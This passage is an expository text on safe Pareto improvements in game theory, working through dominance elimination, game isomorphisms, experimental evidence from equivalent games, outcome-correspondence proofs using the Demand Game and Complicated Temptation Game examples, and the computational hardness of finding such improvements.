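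If two actions are dominated, we can remove them in either order and reach the same game. Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, first published in 2004, uses facts of this kind to prove order independence for a family of procedures. The proofs rely on a lemma that Newman published in 1942. Suppose that two routes from the same game led to different reduced games, and consider the two games just after the routes part. One more removal from each leads to a common game. Whatever that common game reduces to must differ from at least one of the two end results, so at least one of the games after the parting also has two possible end results. We can repeat the argument from there, which would give an endless series of ever smaller games. This is impossible when the players have finitely many actions.

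Sauerberg and Oesterheld credit the uniqueness of the reduced game to Pearce (1984), to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990) and to Apt. The restriction to finite games is necessary. Apt reports that in 2002 Dufwenberg and Stegeman found infinite games in which the order of removal matters.

### Weak dominance

An action weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. It may seem just as sensible to remove weakly dominated actions, but here the order can change the result:

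| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we remove T first, player 2 gets 1 from either action against M, but 0 from L and 1 from R against B, so R now weakly dominates L. Removing L leaves only outcomes with payoffs (2, 1). If we remove B first, L weakly dominates R by the same reasoning, and removing R leaves only outcomes with payoffs (1, 1).

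The earlier proof fails for weak dominance because a weakly dominated action may be worse in only one column. After we remove T and L, M and B both give player 1 a payoff of 2, so M no longer dominates B. If representatives treated weakly dominated actions as the assumption treats strictly dominated ones, they would have to play both R and L in this game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore leave weak dominance out of the assumption.

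Apt describes a narrower version that avoids the contradiction, "nice" weak dominance, which Marx and Swinkels introduced in 1997. It also requires that whenever the player is indifferent between the two actions, every other player is indifferent too. M dominates T and B in this sense. But against M, player 2 is indifferent between L and R while player 1's payoff differs by 1, so neither L nor R ever becomes removable. Whichever of T and B we remove first, we end with player 1 playing M and player 2 choosing between L and R. Marx and Swinkels proved that under nice weak dominance the order of removal never affects the final game, apart from the names of actions and the presence of duplicates with identical payoffs.

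### Dominance by a mixed strategy

An action can also be a bad choice when no single action dominates it. Suppose Aliceland could send a small patrol into the desert (PM), which would get it −2 if Bobbesia demands the desert with its army and 1.2 if Bobbesia refrains:

| Aliceland's strategy | Against DM | Against RM |
|---|---|---|
| **DM** | −3 | 2 |
| **RM** | 0 | 1 |
| **PM** | −2 | 1.2 |
| **Coin toss between DM and RM** | −1.5 | 1.5 |

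Neither DM nor RM dominates PM, because PM is better than DM when Bob plays DM and better than RM when Bob plays RM. But the coin toss is better than PM in both columns. Alice can do better than PM without tossing a coin, because whatever probability she gives to Bob demanding, the coin toss has a higher expected payoff than PM, and the better of DM and RM does at least as well as the coin toss.

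This reasoning requires payoffs that we can average. If PM's payoff against RM were 1.9 instead of 1.2, Aliceland would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but no mixture would dominate PM, because a mixture would have to include DM more than 90% of the time to beat 1.9 and less than two thirds of the time to beat −2.

According to Apt, Osborne and Rubinstein proved in 1994 that the order of removal does not matter for mixed dominance either, so the first assumption could include mixed dominance. The original work on SPIs uses only dominance by single actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also try the stronger version in their paper on applicability, and a later section reports how many more games it makes improvable.

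### When representatives would play a dominated action

The case for elimination depends on the representatives choosing only once. Suppose they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each of them 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. After each round there is another with probability δ, and each representative cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Continued cooperation gives an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now gives 4 and then 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more, even though defection strictly dominates it within each round.

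The ability to make commitments has a similar effect. If Alice and Bob could sign a binding treaty, they might agree to disarm and thus both play dominated actions. Removing DL and RL would then matter, because it would rule out the treaty. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore stipulate that representatives cannot make further commitments.

Two neighbouring countries will probably face each other again, so the stipulation is a real restriction. One could instead draw up a larger table whose actions are complete plans for the repeated dispute or for signing treaties, and then eliminate the dominated plans. But the parliaments would then have to find an improvement on this larger game, which would no longer reduce to the armed corner of the Demand Game.

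### What makes two games isomorphic

The second assumption compares reduced games. An isomorphism from a game (A, u) to a game (A′, u′) matches each player's actions in the first game one-to-one with that player's actions in the second. If Φ(a) is the outcome matched with a, there must be a positive factor λᵢ and a constant cᵢ for each player i such that

uᵢ′(Φ(a)) = λᵢuᵢ(a) + cᵢ for every outcome a.

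The armed corner of the Demand Game is isomorphic to the game that the parliaments would give Alice and Bob. DM is matched with DL and RM with RL, every factor is 1 and every constant is 0. A less obvious case is this game:

| Aliceland (rows) / Bobbesia (columns) | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3, 10 | 1, 20 |
| **Y** | 5, 0 | −5, −30 |

To test whether the games are isomorphic, we compare each player's lowest and highest payoffs, since any isomorphism must match lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Aliceland's are −3 and 2 in the armed corner and −5 and 5 here. Solving −5 = −3λ + c and 5 = 2λ + c gives λ = 2 and c = 1. For Bobbesia, −30 = −3λ + c and 20 = 2λ + c give λ = 10 and c = 0. We then look for a matching of actions that makes all the cells agree. If Y corresponds to DM and X to RM, mutual restraint should give payoffs of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and 10 × 1 = 10, as the table shows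 for (X, X). The other cells also agree, so the games are isomorphic.

If each player has two actions, there are only four matchings to try. With k actions each there are (k!)², which is 36 for three actions and about 13 trillion for ten. There are faster methods than trying them all, but the problem does not seem easy. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that checking whether a given ban on certain actions is an SPI is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same except for the names of their nodes.

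Sauerberg and Oesterheld's definition does not allow us to swap players, because each player is the same party in every game. If we matched Alice's position in one game with Bob's in another, we could not tell whether Alice had gained. Other authors, including Harsanyi and Selten in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection, do allow swaps.

### What an isomorphism preserves

Aliceland ranks lotteries over outcomes in the first game the same way it ranks the matching lotteries in the second. The constant cancels when we subtract one expected payoff from another, and the positive factor cannot reverse the sign of the difference. Best responses, strict dominance and all equilibria therefore carry over, including the probabilities in mixed equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium of the game with actions X and Y, each country plays Y with probability 1/4, just as each demands the desert with probability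 1/4 in the original game.

Two games that should be played alike can differ in the size of their stakes and in their sums of payoffs. In the armed corner, mutual restraint and an unopposed demand by either country each give a total of 2. In the other game, the corresponding totals are 13, 5 and 21. A representative who cared about total payoff would consider the three outcomes equally good in the armed corner but would clearly prefer the one with a total of 21 in the other game. However, that representative would be pursuing something other than the country's payoff.

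Players can rank the outcomes of two games the same way even though the games are not isomorphic. Suppose war gives each country a payoff of −9 instead of −3. The test above then requires −9 = −3λ + c and 2 = 2λ + c, so λ = 2.2 and c = −2.4. Yielding the desert would need a payoff of −2.4, but its payoff is still 0, so the games are not isomorphic. In the mixed equilibrium, the probability q of demanding now satisfies 2 − 11q = 1 − q, so q falls from 1/4 to 1/10. A commission that demanded the desert in the original game might reasonably refrain in this one.

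Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that a definition based on equilibria could not be much broader. Among transformations that convert payoffs player by player and strategy by strategy, only positive affine ones, which multiply payoffs by a positive factor and add a term, preserve the equilibria of every game.

A player's best responses don't change if we add to their payoffs an amount that depends only on the other players' actions, so two games can have the same best responses without being isomorphic. For example, suppose 2 is subtracted from each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other player cooperates. Defecting still gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But mutual cooperation now gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 2, so there is no longer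 a dilemma. Representatives who hoped to cooperate in the first game would have no reason to try in the second. The two games are not isomorphic because isomorphism requires the amount added to a player's payoffs to be the same across the whole table.

### Games with several isomorphisms

Rock–Paper–Scissors has an isomorphism to itself that maps Rock to Paper, Paper to Scissors and Scissors to Rock for both players. If play had to follow every isomorphism, a representative who plays Rock would have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play follows some isomorphism between the two games, without specifying which.

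All isomorphisms between two games have the same effect on payoffs, so having several doesn't stop the players from telling whether a change is safe. Each isomorphism must match a player's lowest payoff in one game with that player's lowest in the other, and the highest with the highest. As in the test above, these two equations determine the factor and the constant. Suppose that a win in Rock–Paper–Scissors pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and that a change adds 1 to every payoff. There are three isomorphisms between the old game and the new one, and under each, both players get 1 more than they would have got in the old game.

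This relies on both representatives using the same isomorphism. Their 2025 paper words the assumption more loosely, so that one isomorphism may translate player 1's action and a different one may translate player 2's. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, each action can correspond to any of the three, so a tie in the old game could correspond to any outcome in the new one. Player 1 might get 1 in the old game and 0 in the new one. The difference does not affect the Demand Game, where war is the only outcome that gives both countries −3, so only one isomorphism is possible.

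Restricting the second assumption to reduced games also prevents a contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors with an extra, strictly dominated option to resign. In the first version, a player who resigns pays the opponent $10 if the opponent plays Rock. In the second, the player pays the $10 if the opponent plays Paper. The only isomorphism between the full games maps Rock to Paper. But if we remove the option to resign, both games become ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors, which the representatives should play the same way each time. If the second assumption applied to the full games, a representative who plays Rock in the first version would have to play both Paper and Rock in the second.

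### Could any representative satisfy both assumptions?

The assumptions are useful only if some possible behaviour satisfies both. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that such behaviour exists by describing representatives who use the book of games from the previous section, which has one page for each type of reduced game. A representative who has to play a game removes strictly dominated actions until none remain, finds the page for the reduced game, translates its recommendation into the action names of the game being played, and follows it. If several translations are possible, all representatives choose among them by the same fixed procedure.

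These representatives satisfy the first assumption because the order of elimination doesn't matter, so a game reduces to the same game whether or not we first remove a dominated action. They satisfy the second because isomorphic reduced games are listed on the same page.

The argument works even if the book's advice is bad. Alice's and Bob's copies may recommend different things, and both may recommend demanding the desert. The two assumptions don't specify how the representatives will play any particular reduced game, only that they will treat matching games alike. The assumptions also fit other ways of simplifying games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later framework allows any reduction method that removes nothing more when applied a second time and that reduces isomorphic games to isomorphic games.

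### Assuming more

With more assumptions, the parliaments could compare more games, but more of their assumptions could be wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider assuming that players reach a pure Nash equilibrium whenever one exists, but find this questionable in games with several. In the Demand Game, the assumption would leave (DM, RM) and (RM, DM) as the only possible outcomes. The parliaments' proposal would still be safe, but it would gain them nothing, because war would already be ruled out.

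They also consider games that players treat differently but in a predictable direction. Both of the following games have equilibria at (H, H) and (L, L). H offers more if the other player also chooses it, and L is the cautious choice:

| Outcome | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **(H, H)** | 8, 8 | 9, 8 |
| **(H, L)** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **(L, H)** | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **(L, L)** | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |

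Every change from the first game to the second makes H more attractive or L less so. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a representative who would play H in the first game would also play H in the second, while one who would play L in the first might play either in the second. The games are not isomorphic, so the two basic assumptions cannot relate them.

### Names and context

Whether two games are isomorphic does not depend on names or context, although Schelling's focal points suggest that these can affect play. If two people win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, both may well say "heads" because people usually mention it first. Heads and tails are interchangeable in the payoff table, so the players would lose this help in coordinating if the options had unfamiliar names.

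The danger for the two countries is that a clash of leaders does not feel like a war, even to someone who is paid as if the two were equally bad. Suppose Alice would have given way to Bob's army but stands up to his leader. The default outcome is then (RM, DM), with payoffs (0, 2), and the new outcome is (DL, DL), with payoffs (1, 1). The change was supposed to be safe, but it lowers Bobbesia's payoff from 2 to 1.

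Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context belongs in the description of the game. If so, the second assumption applies only when there is no such context or when we can translate it together with the actions. Some of the context in this dispute translates easily. An old map that shows the desert in Aliceland's colours favours Aliceland whether the countries send armies or leaders. But if Bobbesia is known for never withdrawing its troops, that reputation has no obvious counterpart when there are no troops. The narrower assumption is easier to defend, but the parliaments must still judge whether anything important is missing from the table.

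### Experiments with equivalent games

Economists have tested whether people play isomorphic games alike, mostly by adding a constant to all the payoffs or multiplying them. Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, gave people with no training in game theory four versions of the same game. In each, A pays well if both players choose it and badly otherwise, while B pays the same whatever the other player does. The payoffs are in Czech koruna, and 30 koruna were worth about a dollar at the time:

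| Version | Both choose A | A against B | B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic** | 80 | 10 | 50 | 48% |
| **Basic minus 60** | 20 | −50 | −10 | 58.2% |
| **Basic times 3** | 240 | 30 | 150 | 47.5% |
| **Basic times 3, minus 180** | 60 | −150 | −30 | 47.5% |

Tripling the payoffs of the basic game made almost no difference. Subtracting 60 raised the share choosing A by about ten percentage points, apparently because B then meant a certain loss. The same effect did not appear at the larger stakes, perhaps because people avoided A for fear of losing 150. Rydval and Ortmann conclude that their results contradict the textbook view that such transformations do not matter.

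Since everyone played every version, we can also see whether individuals were consistent, which matters more for SPIs than overall shares do. In each pair of versions that Rydval and Ortmann compared, around 70% of people made the same choice in both. If each of two players independently has a 70% chance of repeating their choice, both do so in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs. Some of the inconsistency may have nothing to do with the payoffs. Rydval and Ortmann note that in experiments on choices between lotteries, 20% to 35% of people commonly switch. People may also have had little reason to think hard, since only about 15% of pairs were paid, and only for one game drawn at random.

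Hawk–Dove is a closer analogue of the Demand Game. Two players compete for a prize, and "hawk" and "dove" correspond to demanding and refraining. In *The Effect of Subtracting a Constant from all Payoffs*, Feltovich (2011) had people play two versions that differed only by a constant subtracted from every payoff. All payoffs were positive in one version, while in the other they were negative if and only if both players chose hawk. People played the two versions substantially differently, whether they kept the same partner or changed partners at random. The differences were consistent with loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

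In *Loss Aversion in Asymmetric Anti-Coordination Games*, Wen, Masschelein and Ratan (2022) exposed only one of the two players to a possible loss. That player's behaviour changed as loss aversion predicts, but the data did not support the idea that the other player anticipates the change. In a real dispute, this mismatch could produce an outcome with no counterpart in the original game.

These results do not directly refute the second assumption, because it concerns utilities and the experimenters changed amounts of money. If people care especially about avoiding losses, subtracting 60 koruna from every payoff does not subtract a constant from their utilities, and the two games may not be isomorphic. But parliaments that reward their commissions in money face the same difficulty. They can reduce it by leaving the amounts unchanged, as in the proposal for the Demand Game, where the commissions'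 payoffs are the same numbers as in the armed corner. The token game for the seaway dispute, however, turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. If the players treat these numbers like money, a country that would have got 0 for backing down now gains 2, which might make it more willing to back down.

People can also play the same way in games that are not isomorphic. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,120 British adults to play Hawk–Dove once over the internet. A lone hawk got 280 points, two doves got 220 each, and a dove facing a hawk got 160. Two hawks got between 152 and 0 points each, depending on which of seven versions they played. Subtracting 160 and dividing by 60 turns these into the armed corner of the Demand Game, with a payoff from war that ranges from about −0.13 to −2.67. Over this range, the probability of choosing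 hawk in the mixed equilibrium falls from 88% to 27%. A fall that large should have been easy to detect with 160 people in each version, but Bilancini and colleagues found no significant effect of the payoff from war overall. The effect was significant only among people who had to wait at least a minute before choosing.

No payoff in that experiment was negative. People therefore seem to respond less to how bad a conflict is than the theory predicts, and more to whether a payoff counts as a loss than it allows. Waiting made people more responsive to the payoffs, so commissions of experts with plenty of time may behave more as the theory requires, but none of these experiments tested such players.

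Bilancini and colleagues also varied the time people had to decide while keeping the payoffs the same. About 31% chose hawk with no time limit, 40% when they had ten seconds, and 22% when they had to wait and write down their reasons. A payoff table omits time limits, so if a clash of armies would force Alice to decide within hours while a meeting of leaders would give her weeks, she might demand the desert in the first case and refrain in the second, even if the payoffs were identical. The parliaments could guard against this by giving the commissions the same deadline and procedure they would have had in the original dispute.

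A computer program could go further and satisfy both assumptions by design if it worked like the book of games. It would receive only the actions and payoffs, remove the dominated actions and convert what remains to a standard form before choosing, so neither names nor scales could affect its choice. The parliaments would have to trust a program that ignores all context, including context that might help it avoid a war.

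## Proving that a change is safe

If the commissions satisfy both assumptions, the parliaments can prove that their proposal is safe without predicting how anyone will play. The proof combines simple claims about how play of one game relates to play of another, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call outcome correspondences.

### Outcome correspondences

An outcome correspondence is a claim of the form "if the game Γ ended in this outcome, the game Γ′ would end in one of those". We can express it with a set-valued map Φ, which assigns to each outcome a of Γ a set Φ(a) of outcomes of Γ′. The notation Γ ∼Φ Γ′ means that

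Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where Π(Γ) is again the outcome that the representatives would reach in Γ. Whether such a claim is true depends on the representatives as well as on the two payoff tables.

If Φ(a) is empty, the claim implies that the representatives never reach a in Γ, because Γ′ must have some outcome and Φ(a) contains none. The assumption about dominated actions produces claims like this. For example, if we remove DL from Aliceland's actions in the Demand Game, Φ maps the four outcomes in which Aliceland plays DL to the empty set and every other outcome to itself.

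Φ(a) can also contain several outcomes. Suppose we give a player a new action that yields the same payoffs for everyone as one of the player's existing actions. A representative who would have played the existing action might now play either, so Φ maps each outcome with that action to a set of two outcomes. The two standard assumptions never require this, because they map each outcome to at most one outcome.

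Five rules produce new correspondences from old ones:

| Rule | What it allows us to infer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflexivity** | Γ corresponds to itself under the map that sends each outcome to itself | A game ends the way it ends |
| **Symmetry** | If Γ ∼Φ Γ′, then Γ′ ∼Φ⁻¹ Γ, where Φ⁻¹(a′) contains every a with a′ ∈ Φ(a) | Both claims allow the same pairs of outcomes |
| **Transitivity** | If Γ ∼Φ Γ′ and Γ′ ∼Ψ Γ″, then Γ ∼Ψ∘Φ Γ″, where Ψ∘Φ applies Φ and then Ψ | Γ limits how Γ′ can end, and Γ′ limits how Γ″ can end |
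| **Intersection** | If Γ ∼Φ Γ′ and Γ ∼Ξ Γ′, then Γ′ ends in an outcome that both maps allow | Both claims are true of the same outcome |
| **Trivial correspondence** | Any Γ corresponds to any Γ′ under the map that sends each outcome to all outcomes of Γ′ | Γ′ must end in one of its own outcomes |

The original paper lacks the intersection rule, which Oesterheld and Conitzer added in 2025. The rule is useful when we have separate information about each representative. Suppose Aliceland's parliament knows only that Alice would demand with her leader wherever she would have demanded with her army. Then (DM, DM) could correspond to (DL, DL) or (DL, RL). If Bobbesia's parliament knows the same about Bob, (DM, DM) could correspond to (DL, DL) or (RL, DL). Only (DL, DL) is in both sets, so together the parliaments can infer that a war would become a clash of leaders.

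### From correspondences to safe Pareto improvements

Let Γˢ be a changed version of Γ, and let u be the original players' payoffs. A map Φ from the outcomes of Γ to those of Γˢ is Pareto-improving if u(aˢ) ≥ u(a) for every outcome a of Γ and every aˢ in Φ(a). An outcome with an empty set passes automatically, because there is nothing to compare it with. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem is then:

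Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if Γ ∼Φ Γˢ for some Pareto-improving Φ.

For the "if" part, suppose that such a Φ exists and that Γ would have ended in a. Then Γˢ is certain to end in a member of Φ(a), and every member gives each player at least as much as a does. This holds for every a, so u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, as the definition of an SPI requires.

For the "only if" part, suppose that Γˢ is an SPI, and for each outcome a of Γ, let Φ(a) contain every outcome of Γˢ that is a Pareto improvement on a. This map is Pareto-improving by construction. Because Γˢ is an SPI, its outcome is certain to be a Pareto improvement on the outcome of Γ, so it is certain to lie in Φ(Π(Γ)). Therefore Γ ∼Φ Γˢ.

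The "only if" part shows that "this change is safe" is itself an outcome correspondence. It does not help the parliaments verify their proposal, because it assumes that the change is safe. The "if" part is more useful because it lets them connect the two games through a chain of intermediate games, and they only have to compare payoffs between the two ends of the chain.

The theorem covers weak improvements. To show that an SPI is strict, we also need a default outcome that has positive probability and where the change is certain to bring a gain.

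### The proof for the Demand Game

Let Γ be the Demand Game, Γ′ its armed corner and Γˢ the game that the parliaments want Alice and Bob to play.

1. DM strictly dominates DL and RL for both countries. We remove these four actions one at a time and combine the steps by transitivity. This gives Γ ∼Φ Γ′, where Φ maps the four armed outcomes to themselves and the other twelve to the empty set.
2. Γ′ and Γˢ contain no strictly dominated actions, and they are isomorphic if we match DM with DL and RM with RL. This is the only isomorphism between them, so Γ′ ∼Ψ Γˢ, where Ψ is this matching.
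3. By transitivity, Γ ∼Ψ∘Φ Γˢ.

It remains to compare the countries' true payoffs in the four cells that Φ has not ruled out:

| Default outcome | Countries' payoffs | New outcome | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −3, −3 | (DL, DL) | 1, 1 |
| (DM, RM) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 |
| (RM, DM) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 |
| (RM, RM) | 1, 1 | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 |

No payoff falls, so Ψ∘Φ is Pareto-improving and the proposal is an SPI. The improvement is strict if war has positive probability under the default.

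Each country gains 4 where there would have been a war and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is 4 times the probability of war. In the mixed equilibrium, this gain raises each country's expected payoff from 3/4 to 1.

The proof fails at step 2 if the parliaments disarm without the artificial payoff of −3. The new game then reduces to (DL, DL) alone and is not isomorphic to the armed corner. Only the trivial correspondence connects the two, and it is not Pareto-improving.

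### When only one player changes instructions

The parliaments' proposal requires both countries to give new instructions. An SPI is unilateral if only one player does so, while the other players' representatives keep all their actions and their true payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two players each deploy a robot. Each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2, and they are more effective if they choose the same one. They also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 2 can control access to it tightly (C) or leave access free (F), and Robot 1 can try to steal from it (T) or refrain (R). The number after each letter is the project:

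| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | F1 | F2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **T2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **R1** | 3, 5 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both T1 and T2 strictly dominate R1 and R2. If Robot 1 is certain to steal, C1 and C2 strictly dominate F1 and F2 for Player 2. This leaves the top-right corner, where the robots still have to settle on a project. Player 1 does better if both choose Project 2, and Player 2 if both choose Project 1.

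Player 1 can improve on this alone by telling Robot 1 to choose only between R1 and R2 and to act on new payoffs against F1 and F2:

| Robot 1 (rows) / Robot 2 (columns) | F1 | F2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 2, 5 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Robot 2 can see that theft is no longer possible, and F1 and F2 now strictly dominate C1 and C2. The remaining game is isomorphic to the old top-right corner if we match T1 with R1, T2 with R2, C1 with F1 and C2 with F2. Robot 1 acts on the same numbers as before, and each of Robot 2's payoffs is exactly 1 higher. The players' true payoffs change as follows:

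| Default outcome | Players' payoffs | New outcome | Payoffs the robots act on | Players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T1, C1) | 2, 4 | (R1, F1) | 2, 5 | 3, 5 |
| (T1, C2) | 1, 1 | (R1, F2) | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |
| (T2, C1) | 1, 1 | (R2, F1) | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| (T2, C2) | 4, 2 | (R2, F2) | 4, 3 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every case. Player 2's constant of 1 is a real gain because Robot 2 acts on Player 2's true payoffs in both games.

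One part of the chain goes from the original game to its top-right corner, then to the corresponding part of the new game. To get from there to the whole new game, we have to put C1 and C2 back. This reverses an elimination, so the proof uses the symmetry rule.

Player 1 could guarantee a payoff of 5 by committing Robot 1 to R2, since Robot 2's best reply is F2. But this is not safe for Player 2, who would get 3 and might have received 4 under the default.

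### Two kinds of safe Pareto improvement

The proof is shorter for the Prisoner's Dilemma when the representatives are only allowed to cooperate. The original game reduces to mutual defection and the new game has a single outcome, so the trivial correspondence maps mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which both players prefer. We don't need to assume anything about isomorphic games.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that every SPI under the two standard assumptions is either a simple SPI or an isomorphism SPI, as in these examples. In a simple SPI, every outcome left in the new game after elimination is at least as good for everyone as every outcome left in the old one. In an isomorphism SPI, the two reduced games are isomorphic, and each new outcome only has to be at least as good for everyone as the one it replaces. Both kinds also require a gain in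 at least one case.

The book of games from the previous section shows why there is no third kind of SPI. If the two reduced games are isomorphic, the representatives look them up on the same page, so play in one translates into play in the other. If they are not isomorphic, they are on different pages, and the assumptions don't connect the advice on those pages. Any remaining outcome of the old game could then be paired with any remaining outcome of the new one, so the change is safe only if every such pair is an improvement, which makes it a simple SPI.

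A more elaborate chain of intermediate games doesn't help either. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that we can rearrange any chain of elimination and isomorphism steps so that all eliminations come first, then a single isomorphism, then any reversed eliminations.

Simple SPIs rest on weaker assumptions, so the experiments in which people played equivalent games differently are not evidence against them. But simple SPIs help little when the players' interests really conflict. A simple SPI on the Demand Game would have to give each country at least 2, the most it can get in the armed corner, and no outcome does that. The Complicated Temptation Game has no simple SPI either, because one would have to give each player at least 4, and no outcome does.

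Further assumptions make other kinds of SPI possible. For the previous section's two games with actions H and L, we again assume that a representative who would play H in the first game would also play H in the second. We also assume that the representatives always reach a pure equilibrium, so both games end in (H, H) or (L, L). Then (H, H) in the first game corresponds to (H, H) in the second, and the payoffs go from (8, 8) to (9, 8). (L, L) in the first game corresponds to either outcome in the second, and the payoffs go from (7, 7) to (9, 8) or stay the same. The second game is therefore an SPI on the first. It is not an isomorphism SPI because the games are not isomorphic, and it is not a simple SPI because (L, L) in the second game is worse than (H, H) in the first.

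### Improvements that only remove actions

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study a change they call disarmament, in which players commit not to use certain actions. Disarmament needs no artificial payoffs, and an observer can check it by watching what happens.

The game from the previous section, in which player 1 chooses T or R and player 2 chooses C or F, has a simple SPI of this kind. By default it reduces to (T, C), with payoffs (1, 2). If player 1 gives up T, player 2 switches to F, and each player gets 4.

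Removing actions can also produce an isomorphism SPI, but only if the true payoffs fit the default ones. In the Complicated Temptation Game, suppose Player 1 bans theft but lets Robot 1 act on Player 1's true payoffs. These are 3 at (R1, F1), 3 at (R1, F2), 2 at (R2, F1) and 5 at (R2, F2). The default payoffs at the matching outcomes are 2, 1, 1 and 4, so an isomorphism would have to add 1 to each. This works everywhere except at (R1, F2), where the payoff would have to be 2 but is 3. If it were 2, Player 1 could safely improve the game just by banning theft. Because it is 3, Robot 1 faces a slightly different problem from the default one, and we cannot be sure that it would choose the matching project.

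### How hard it is to find an improvement

In a small game, one can look for SPIs by hand. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a general method for changes that, like the parliaments' proposal, give the representatives new objectives. One first reduces the game, then assigns each remaining action to an action of the same player in the original game, using no action twice, so that every remaining outcome corresponds to one that is at least as good for everyone. If this succeeds, one tells the representatives to choose among the assigned actions and to value each new outcome as they would have valued the one it replaces.

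In the Demand Game, each country can assign its two remaining actions to two of four actions in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so there are 144 assignments, almost all of which fail. (DM, RM) can only map to itself or to (DL, RL), because no other cell gives Aliceland at least 2 and Bobbesia at least 0. Likewise, (RM, DM) can only map to itself or to (RL, DL). If only one of these outcomes maps to itself, (RM, RM) maps to a cell where only one country is armed, and the unarmed country gets −5. If both map to themselves, nothing changes. If neither does, the result is the parliaments' proposal, which is therefore the only SPI of its kind on this game.

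The number of assignments grows quickly with the number of actions. If each player has 20 actions and 10 remain after elimination, there are about 4.5 × 10²³ assignments. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an improving assignment exists is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds an improving one, if it exists, in polynomial time (a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the game). Such a method could also be used to solve a huge range of other hard problems in polynomial time.

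The proof uses the subgraph isomorphism problem, which asks whether a large network contains a copy of a smaller one. One can write a network as a table with a 1 wherever two nodes have a link and a 0 elsewhere. Oesterheld and Conitzer build a game whose reduced part contains the small network's table as payoffs. Some of the eliminated outcomes contain the large network's table. A safe change must send every payoff of 1 to a payoff of at least 1, and therefore every link in the small network to a link in the large one. Anyone who could always find SPIs quickly could therefore find copies of networks quickly.

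This result is about the worst case. The difficulty comes mainly from the size of the reduced game. If the players have m actions in total and l of them survive elimination, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps, which is manageable when l is small. In their paper on the applicability of SPIs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. They used a standard depth-first search, which builds a solution piece by piece and backtracks when it gets stuck, and found SPIs with new objectives in about 6.4% of the games. The main run, which also covered several other kinds of SPI, took about 17 hours on a laptop.

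If a change only removes actions, even checking whether it is safe is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which is probably easier than the NP-complete problems but has no known polynomial-time solution. Players who only remove actions have to discover whether a matching between the two games exists, whereas players who assign new objectives choose the matching themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that checking is just as hard if one player gives up a single action, because one removal can set off a chain of eliminations that leads to a completely different reduced game. Finding a suitable set of actions to remove is NP-complete, even if only one of two players gives anything up.

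### Reasoning from other assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a finite list of games and any consistent set of correspondences between them, such as ones based on context or focal points. They ask whether these correspondences imply that one game is a safe improvement on another. This problem is co-NP-complete, which means that "no" is the answer that is easy to check. A change can be shown to be unsafe by describing one way of playing all the games that fits every assumption and makes somebody worse off, while showing that it is safe requires ruling out every such possibility.

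The five rules are not always enough to prove that a safe change is safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a 1974 example by Ugo Montanari, which we can describe as four games that each end in red, green or blue. Suppose that no two of them end in the same colour. This is impossible with four games and three colours, but we can't derive the contradiction from the rules. If the first game ends in red, the second may end in green or blue, and the third may then end in any colour. We therefore learn nothing new about the first and third games by applying transitivity. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapt the example to construct a consistent set of assumptions under which a change is safe but we can't prove it with the rules.

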